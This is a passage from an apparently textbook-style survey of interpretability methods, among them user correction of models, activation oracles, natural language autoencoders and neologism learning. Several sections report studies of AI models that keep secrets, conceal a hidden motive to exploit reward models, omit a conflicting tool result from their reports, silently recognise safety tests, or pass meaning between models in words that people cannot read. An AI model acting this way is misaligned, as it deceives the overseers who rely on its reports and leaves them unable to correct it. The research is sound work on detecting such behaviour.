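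The effort required of users also depends on how training uses their corrections. Ross and colleagues trained a network on small artificial images that either of two rules could classify correctly. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch rules, but 50 were enough when every training batch included marked images.

Sometimes users don't need to mark anything. Ross and colleagues trained a series of models, penalising each for relying on the pixels that had mattered most to earlier ones. An expert could then choose between them. On the digits with grey squares, the second model matched normal accuracy. The expert still has to recognise the right model, and by the end of the series some models were using the squares again.

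The effect of feedback on trust is less clear. Teso and colleagues argue that people are more likely to trust a model if they can control it and watch it change. They also warn that users may stop giving feedback if the system disregards it. The principles they endorse include always acting on feedback, explaining its effects, and making changes easy to reverse.

These principles are difficult to follow when retraining a neural network. EluciDebug changes the weight that the user edits, whereas retraining with a penalty has to balance the penalty against the classification error, so the correction may only partly succeed. The penalty can also have side effects, as the rule about grey did. The bird experiment doesn't show whether correcting a model increases trust, because each round had new participants, who never saw the effects of their own corrections. More trust isn't always the right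 outcome, since someone who discovers that a model recognises cubes by their colour has a good reason to trust it less.

### Adding a missing concept

A user can correct a model only in terms that the two share. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) propose that AI systems communicate with people in symbols that already have a meaning for them. They leave open whether a system also needs symbols for its internal reasoning. The alternatives are that people learn the machine's internal representations, or that both sides exchange raw data such as images and videos, which they consider far too demanding for people in complex tasks. They point out that people invent words even for skills that are hard to describe, such as "pick and roll" in basketball.

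The initial vocabulary can come from users, developers or documents about the subject. The system needs a classifier for each concept, as TCAV does. These classifiers will make mistakes, so the system should account for their accuracy or ask the user when it is uncertain.

A system's vocabulary of concepts will usually be incomplete. Suppose a user asks a delivery-planning system why it didn't send a truck over a bridge. The system can run its internal model on many situations and look for a condition that separates successful crossings from failed ones. If its only concepts are "truck", "wheel" and "wet road", it may not find one. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a system that treats a failed search as a sign that its vocabulary is incomplete. The system could then highlight the relevant parts of the failed crossings, as a heatmap does, and ask the user for a new concept. If the user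 supplies "overloaded" with some examples, the system can answer that the truck would have to be less heavily loaded.

A wrong explanation is harder to deal with than no explanation. If all the overloaded trucks in the sample happened to be on wet roads, the system would wrongly give rain as the explanation and never ask for another concept. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that systems should always keep some uncertainty about such conclusions. Sometimes the user lacks the concept, and the system may have to teach it, perhaps with an invented word.

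### When a machine's concept matches a person's

A familiar name doesn't guarantee that a model's concept matches the user's. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines a match through a game. A person has a knob for each of their own concepts, such as size and colour, and can see the machine's concept values on a display. They turn one knob at a time, and if they can work out which machine value corresponds to it, they can give that value the same name.

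Let Gᵢ be the person's concepts and Mⱼ the machine's values. The two are *aligned* if each machine value that is supposed to be interpretable has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Nⱼ is independent random noise. There are two conditions:

- Mⱼ depends on only one of the person's concepts. As long as that concept stays fixed, changing the others has no effect on Mⱼ.
- On average over the noise, Mⱼ always rises or always falls as the concept increases.

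Suppose size and redness each range from 0 to 1, and consider four possible machine values:

| Machine value | Depends on one concept | Always rises or always falls | Can take the name "size" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × size + 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 − size | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the scale reversed |
| size + redness | No | Yes, for size | No |
| (size − 0.5)² | Yes | No | No |

The last value contains information only about size, but it is the same for the smallest and largest objects. Disentanglement ensures only the first condition, so Marconato and colleagues consider it insufficient.

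They also prove that aligned concepts can't leak. The leaky sparrow model, for example, breaks the first condition because its value for "striped" changed with the beak. A model may satisfy the conditions on its training data and still break them on other data. In one experiment, a model learned shape and size from objects in the centre of the picture. When the objects moved towards the corners, the values for shape and size also revealed the objects' position.

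Real concepts often affect each other, as when heating a piece of metal changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to such cases, and to groups of related values, such as the coordinates of a position. The relationship within a group must then be simple enough for the person to follow, which the researchers see as something for user studies to test.

Alignment is relative to a particular person. The term "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. The definition of alignment doesn't require the model to use the concept, so alignment doesn't replace tests of faithfulness.

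A real photograph has no setting for how "sporty" it is, so researchers compare the model's values with labelled examples. The labels may come from people who use the word differently from the person reading the explanation.

### Explanation as a conversation

In a conversation, a person can ask what the machine means by a word. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should help people understand them over many exchanges. Been Kim, the lead author, also led the work on TCAV. *Agentic interpretability* has three main features:

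- The model offers clarifications and suggests questions without waiting for the user to ask.
- The explanation develops over several exchanges.
- The model keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and the user gradually forms a better picture of the model.

A loan applicant might ask what "irregular income" covers, then whether seasonal work counts. The model could go back over a point that confused the applicant. Without information about the applicant, it would have to guess how much detail to give or cover everything at length.

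The examples in the proposal are hypothetical. In one, developers question a model trained on the whole history of their project, including its failed experiments. Based on what the developers seem to know, the model suggests hypotheses and points out patterns they have missed.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could use its picture of the user to mislead that person more effectively, and a conversation may never reach the behaviour that matters. For high-stakes work, such as looking for hidden goals, they therefore recommend methods that examine a model's internals. In 2025 they judged that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and they thought it was a good time to develop the approach. Even a cooperative model's picture of the user can affect its behaviour in subtle, unwanted ways.

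A model that intends to be honest can still give unfaithful explanations, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may also invent things when describing its own limitations. When a user asks a follow-up question, the model's answer can therefore be clearer but still describe a process that never happened.

Conversations are also hard to evaluate. The result depends on the user's questions, so two people may get different explanations of the same output, and researchers can't easily repeat the exchange or isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users for some tests, while still measuring whether real people do better at a task such as finding a fault in a model. They also suggest having the model end with a summary that other people could check.

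Their most promising idea for uncooperative models is to suppress or strengthen some of the network's activations while asking the model to explain the effect, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with the effects the researchers observed, though an honest but mistaken explanation could also conflict with them.

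## Translating a model's internal states into sentences

When a language model explains its own answer, it produces text it has learned to write, which may not match the activations behind that answer. A *verbalizer* is a language model trained to take another model's activations and describe them in sentences.

A sentence can express more than a weighted list of concepts because it can state how the concepts are related. Suppose the list for one message is "English" 0.9, "Russian" 0.8 and "native speaker" 0.6. The list could be the same whether the model represents the writer as a Russian writing in English or as an English speaker asking about Russian. A sentence can distinguish these cases, and it can also express doubt, as in "probably not a native speaker".

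A verbalizer's fluency is not evidence that its descriptions are true, because it is a full language model and can write a sensible sentence about almost anything. If an activation reveals only that a text concerns a Korean dynasty, the verbalizer may add the name of a king. It may also draw conclusions that the original model never drew.

### Training on questions with known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations. To use an *activation oracle*, a researcher runs the model under study on a text and records its activations at one layer for some of the *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The researcher then writes a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder in front of it for each recorded activation. The oracle is a copy of the same model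 with extra training. At each placeholder, it adds the recorded activation z to its own activation a, after scaling z to the same length as a:

a′ = a + ‖a‖ × z / ‖z‖

If a is (3, 4) and z is (0, 2), then a has length 5, so z becomes (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9).

Training requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

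- Questions about conversations in which the model had special instructions, such as to act like a pirate. The answers follow from the instructions.
- Yes-or-no questions based on existing labelled collections, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. Any text supplies the answers.

They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that examined the models' internals. For a model that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. A third group of models had learned whether the user was a man or a woman but denied knowing. On one of the three tasks, the oracle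 did worse than a method that used no activations and instead began a user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

An oracle may recover the original text from the activations and answer from that, which reveals nothing about how the model interpreted the text. Researchers call this *text inversion*. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then recorded activations for a prompt that contained only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The prompt doesn't mention her favourite food, so the oracle has to get it from what the model has learned. Accuracy was about 14% for open models, up from about 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles evidently recovered something beyond the text, though most of their answers were wrong. The highest achievable accuracy is unclear, because the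 models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate, and finds flaws in both the conversational questions and the token prediction task. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers, and training on text the model itself wrote.

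The larger difficulty is that oracles are trained on questions with known answers. Researchers can look up what a text contains or what instructions a model received, but not what the model was computing when it made a strange mistake. An oracle therefore has to generalise from the easy questions to the hard ones. Its training also doesn't teach it to express uncertainty, so it often gives a definite answer when it is only guessing.

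### Answers that pass through a set of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made such answers easier to check by restricting what the verbalizer receives. An encoder computes the strength of 32,768 learned concepts from each token's activation z and keeps only the 16 strongest. It then turns these back into a list of numbers that a language model, the decoder, can use:

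E(z) = W₂ × TopK(W₁z + b)

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b. TopK keeps the 16 largest values and changes the rest to zero. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to that question. The decoder receives the question and the concepts but not the original activation.

Most of the training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The model under study read the first 32, and the encoder compressed its activations for tokens 17 to 32. The decoder learned to predict the last 16 tokens from these compressed activations. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumed about a user, such as the user's job. They kept only conversations in which the model's answers to several questions were consistent with the assumption. On two attributes left out of this training,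 gender and age, the decoder eventually did about as well as one that read the full activations. The compression did reduce performance on some complex tasks.

The benefit is that a person can trace the decoder's answer to a small set of concepts. For example, when a model refuses a harmful request, its stated reason is typically the user's safety, but the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Concepts related to liability were indeed active. Huang and colleagues conclude only that this suggests liability influenced the refusal. Their caution is reasonable because an active concept may have no effect on the output.

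The concepts still need labels, which an automatic program writes. In one case where the model had assumed that the user was male, the labels of the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Both names fit the answer, but neither label explicitly links the concept to men.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic removed the need for known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They judge a description of an activation by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. The method is a concept autoencoder that uses a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of concept values.

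It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The *verbalizer* V receives a fixed request for a description, with the activation z inserted in place of one token. It writes a text t.
- The *reconstructor* R reads t and produces an estimate of z. It contains only the layers up to the one that z came from, followed by a simple linear step.

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

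L = average of ‖z − R(t)‖²

The researchers report success as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖z − z̄‖²)

Here z̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned z̄ for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and z̄, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

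A new verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model it was copied from has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude receives only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

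The main training is reinforcement learning, because the verbalizer chooses its words by sampling and gradients can't pass through that choice. Each step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations.
2. For each one, have the verbalizer write several descriptions.
3. Run the reconstructor on each description and score it by −‖z − R(t)‖².
4. Make the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that scored best for that activation.
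5. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

If three descriptions of one activation have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training favours the one with 0.2. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from the kind of text it wrote at the start. By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

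The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. The verbalizer could write "teapot" for every text about Korean history if the reconstructor learned to interpret the word that way. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers checked the finished versions for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing still got steadily worse during training.

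The loss doesn't penalize a false statement either, if the reconstructor can produce the same activation from it as from a true one. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether the descriptions are true of the model.

### Changing a description to change the output

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should change the model's output predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its internal state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

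The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout this description. They ran the reconstructor on both versions, took the difference Δ, and added it to the real activation at the end of the first line:

z → z + α‖z‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the change succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

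The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have made that word more likely whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. The resulting change in activation made odd answers more common than a random change did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

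Descriptions can also suggest causes that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for training but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. An activation oracle would have helped only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language, and even then the question itself could have suggested the answer.

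### A search for a hidden motive

To test whether the descriptions help with a whole investigation, the researchers used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

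The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the variant and use different sets of tools. It won only if it established that the variant knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models, so finding the chocolate alone wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until the model's verdicts matched theirs on 22 reports.

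Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who had the descriptions but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the variant's internals. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits but not for the motive that connected them.

That is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the investigations still failed. The choice of layer also matters. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer covered some of the variant's habits but not reward models. When auditors could search just the early training documents, they usually found the fictional study almost at once, and the descriptions didn't help further. The tool is therefore most useful when the relevant training data are unavailable or hard to find.

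### Which details are invented

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For example, the description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by running the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text.

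| Type of claim | Example | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of a Korean dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | It mentions a figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the subject. For instance, one description named a well-known Korean chronicle that didn't appear in the text, which was about Korean historical records. The wrong chronicle's name still helps the reconstructor because it indicates that the text is about Korean history, which helps explain why training doesn't remove such errors. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction most, and deleting false but related ones harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

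Repetition is a more practical guide to which claims are true. The researchers compared the description at the last token of each text with those at the tokens just before it, and found that true claims were more likely to recur. This is probably because neighbouring activations all contain information about the theme, whereas the verbalizer makes up a new name each time one is missing. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and put little weight on single details. A verbalizer with a fixed bias could still repeat the same mistake, so repetition doesn't prove that a claim is true.

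All of these checks test claims about the text. A claim about the model's internal state, such as "the model is considering a rhyme with rabbit," cannot be checked against the text, and the error rate for such claims is unknown.

### Tests on open models

Anthropic released autoencoders for several open models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) introduced a website where anyone can try the ones for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They warned that the autoencoders' descriptions can be wrong and asked other researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game.

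One group of outside researchers tested whether descriptions reveal the steps of a calculation. They gave open models about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions and required an immediate answer, so any intermediate steps had to take place in the activations. They then read the description at the last token before the answer. In one of the best cases, the problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description for Gemma contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

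Few descriptions were as coherent as this. The others often included the right answer among several other numbers, along with methods unrelated to the problem. Of the descriptions for the 763 problems Gemma got wrong, only two indicated the mistake reasonably clearly. Even in the good cases, the verbalizer may have recovered the type of problem and the likely answer, then invented steps to connect them. The rebuilt activations were too inaccurate to rule this out.

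The researchers also tried to correct Gemma's mistakes by editing descriptions, as in the rabbit experiment. On 65 problems that seemed suitable, the edit meant for the problem led to the right answer 11 times, and an edit from another problem did so 10 times. Apparently, almost any disturbance could sometimes change a wrong answer. A successful edit is therefore convincing only if unrelated edits of the same strength fail.

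Another outside test, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B, examined how much the warm start shapes the descriptions. The researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary Claude wrote. The verbalizer copied the sentence at first, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation.

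False summaries had a more lasting effect. When Claude was told to make every statement in its summaries false, 99.3% of the finished verbalizer's claims were false. Yet its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 with normal summaries. One likely explanation is that the false summaries almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that this part of a description contributes most to the reconstruction. Even with normal summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

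This was a small model with limited training data, and the descriptions for Opus 4.6 contained a much higher share of true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. But the experiment confirms that a description can allow a good reconstruction and still be false. It also suggests that much of what makes descriptions believable comes from the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start.

### Self-explanations and monitoring

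A different weakness of a model's ordinary explanations is that they can leave out things that affected the answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 had to use the tool, but it reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and attribution graphs supported this. Huang and colleagues likewise found that their decoder could reveal when a model had used a hint, even when asking the model did not.

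Translating internal states into sentences matters for safety tests because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases that the model had recognised it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% for real conversations with users.

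Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It generally fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. But a conversation counted if one of 50 randomly chosen tokens produced a description that indicated suspicion, so the percentages don't estimate how strongly the model suspected a test. In a test involving blackmail, the measure also missed suspicions that the model had written down.

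A simpler approach is to ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test. But it could then reread the whole conversation and notice clues that played no part in its original answer, and it might not answer honestly. A verbalizer limits both problems because it receives only a single activation from the moment in question, but it can still invent things.

The need for such tools is growing as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. In May 2026, however, Anthropic considered that its autoencoders required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because they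 generate hundreds of tokens to describe each activation.

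## Teaching people and models concepts that have no word

A verbalizer describes activations in words that people already use, and those words may not fit a concept that only the model has. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move and went on to win. The move may have come from a general pattern on the board that the program recognised but people have no name for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use this example to argue that people and machines need new words, or *neologisms*, to understand each other.

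### The case for new words

The premise of this work is that people and machines divide the world differently. Each has concepts the other lacks, and even the concepts they seem to share may differ. On this view, interpretability is a two-way communication problem. People have to convey their concepts to a model to control it, and learn the model's concepts to understand it.

When people often need to mention something that has no name, they coin a word for it, such as "doomscroll". A word is shorter than a description and combines with other words. "House" is part of "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be hard to build from a paragraph describing a house.

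Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word survives only if it is general enough to reuse and specific enough to inform. Hardly anyone would need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, which they compare to a complete account of a network's arithmetic. The word "thing" applies to so much that a listener learns almost nothing from it, and they compare it to a record of the network's inputs and outputs. They have no formula for the right level, so in practice the test is whether people keep using the word.

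A new word can also keep people from wrongly assuming that a model's category matches a human one. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have made that assumption less likely.

A learner can have a name for a concept without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues add that the concept must be within the learner's reach. They borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help.

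### Four objections

One objection is that larger models will come to share people's concepts anyway. Within a few years, language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing good poetry and code, and the remaining differences might disappear in the same way. Chess is good evidence for this. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations. Apparently, very different learners can arrive at the same ideas because those ideas help them win.

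Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will widen once machines surpass them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, provide some support. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-strength chess network, but with only 50–65% accuracy in deeper layers. This drop counts against the idea that stronger play always brings a network closer to human thinking. It doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain unfamiliar concepts, because they may have discarded information that was no longer useful for choosing a move.

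A second objection is that existing words are enough. Language can describe an unlimited number of things, and people often extend their knowledge by combining old words. If nobody can describe what a new word means, it is hard to see how anyone could understand it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may always be possible, but argue that it may be too long to use. This claim is much weaker than their paper's title, because it makes new words convenient rather than necessary. How much new words help then depends on how long the descriptions have to be, which needs to be tested by experiment.

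Other researchers would prefer a complete map of a network's circuits, which would account for every output, including rare and dangerous ones that a vocabulary might miss. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that anyone could make one for a large model, and point out that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without fully understanding the worm. The comparison is imperfect, since researchers can record and change every number in an artificial network, but it shows that a complete map still needs interpretation.

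Every explanation of a model has to choose a level of abstraction. A precise account could describe layers, single units, program code, silicon or atoms, and an account in terms of atoms would be useless. The most demanding objection, that any omitted detail could be the one that matters, therefore doesn't justify rejecting abstraction altogether. But a word can still leave out something important, so circuit-level work is still useful for checking whether the word corresponds to something the model uses.

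### Training a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on language models, which represent each word or word fragment by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Their method has six steps:

1. Freeze all of the model's weights.
2. Add one new word to its vocabulary, with an embedding copied from an unrelated word such as "accurate" or "single".
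3. Take ordinary questions and add "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. Pair each question with a reply that shows the concept and one that the model would normally give.
4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the first kind of reply more likely.
5. Ask the model what the word means. The researchers call its answer a *self-verbalization*.
6. Replace the new word with this answer and check whether the model still behaves as intended. This is *plug-in evaluation*.

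Let y⁺ be the reply that shows the concept and y⁻ the ordinary one. For each, r is the logarithm of its probability under the current embedding divided by its probability before training. The training loss is

L = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) − log σ(βr⁺)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. The first term rewards the model for preferring y⁺ to y⁻. The second rewards it for making y⁺ more likely in absolute terms, so it can't succeed just by making y⁻ less likely. Before training, both values of r are 0 and the loss is 1.39. With β = 0.2, r⁺ = 5 and r⁻ = −5, it falls to 0.44.

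Because the rest of the model is frozen, a prompt without the new word gets the same response as before. The model never receives a definition of the word, so any correct description has to come from the embedding's effect on the model.

The researchers trained words for seven concepts in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They measured success as the share of the gap closed between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training replies:

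(result − normal) / (training replies − normal)

For example, Gemma normally wrote answers of 787 words, and the training replies for "short" averaged 90. With the new word, Gemma wrote about 55 words, so the score was 105%.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
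| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The 83% depends on a second model as well as on Gemma's self-knowledge. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, condensed the answers into an instruction. Gemini could have based the instruction partly on how Gemma behaved in its answers, not just on how it described itself. The researchers suspect this happened with "like".

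A high score also doesn't prove that a description means the same as the word. The training replies for "wrong answers" were factually wrong or otherwise flawed. The description that scored 127% was a request for things like random characters, misspellings and unfinished sentences. The word and the description both produce wrong answers, but a person who read the description would expect gibberish rather than a mistake stated confidently.

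The synonyms did much worse. Without "single sentence", the first synonym would average 15%. Many synonyms also resemble the word whose embedding the researchers started from. The words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique" and "solitary". These synonyms may therefore partly reflect the starting word rather than what the new word came to mean.

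### Whether existing words would have done

These seven concepts are a poor test of whether new words are needed, because the researchers produced the training replies with plain English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) directly compared new words with instructions on another model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. Their new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the original instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instructions 85.7%.

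Hewitt and colleagues also tried a concept that is harder to put into words: replies to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. Gemma produced such replies 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with a trained word. This is better evidence for new words, although the trained word was compared with examples rather than with a careful description.

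A large part of the argument for new words is that they can be combined, but the results are mixed. Words trained with a single phrasing closed 101% of the gap when the test used the same phrasing, 75% with other phrasings and 52% when a prompt combined two new words. Training with 16 phrasings, some of them negated, raised the results to 96% for other phrasings and 76% for combined words. When Park and colleagues combined their two words, the score for child-friendly answers fell to 23.4%.

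Stronger models may not need a trained embedding. When the researchers defined a new word with ten examples in the prompt, Gemma closed 46% of the gap and Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. People also learn many words from examples, so this result supports using new words but makes the training method less important.

### A synonym that works only for machines

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, it falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." Its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training replies averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap.

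The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym* because it affects models in a way people wouldn't expect from its ordinary meaning.

The awkwardness of asking for a "lack answer" probably doesn't explain the shorter replies, because asking for a "record answer", which uses another of Gemma's synonyms, left the average at 42.8 sentences. However, the researchers didn't ask people what they would write if someone requested a "lack answer", and some might well write less. Gemma and Gemini are also both Google models, so the result doesn't show how many other models share the association.

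If a model explained its behaviour by saying that it was giving a "lack answer", a person would probably expect something to be missing or inadequate. Plug-in evaluation would support the explanation, since the word does shorten the model's replies, but the person would still misunderstand it. This evaluation measures whether a word has the right effect on a model. To test whether the word also informs people, researchers would have to ask people to use it to predict the model's replies.

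Machine-only synonyms could also make communication between models harder to supervise. Park and colleagues relate these synonyms to an experiment in which a model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. Another model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls, although people could see no meaning in them. "Lack" is a mild case because researchers can discover its effect by trying it. But a person who only reads a message between two models would have no reason to suspect that an ordinary word has a second meaning.

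### Finding chess concepts that people may lack

People can sometimes learn a concept without having a word for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used only examples to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero.

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same point in an inferior line. The method looks for a concept vector v with mostly zero entries that satisfies

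v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Suppose each activation vector has two numbers. The preferred line gives (2, 1) and then (3, 0), and the inferior line gives (1, 3) and then (2, 4). The vector (1, 0) satisfies the condition because 2 ≥ 1 and 3 ≥ 2, so it may represent something that the preferred plan increases. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

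- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions showing a concept. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
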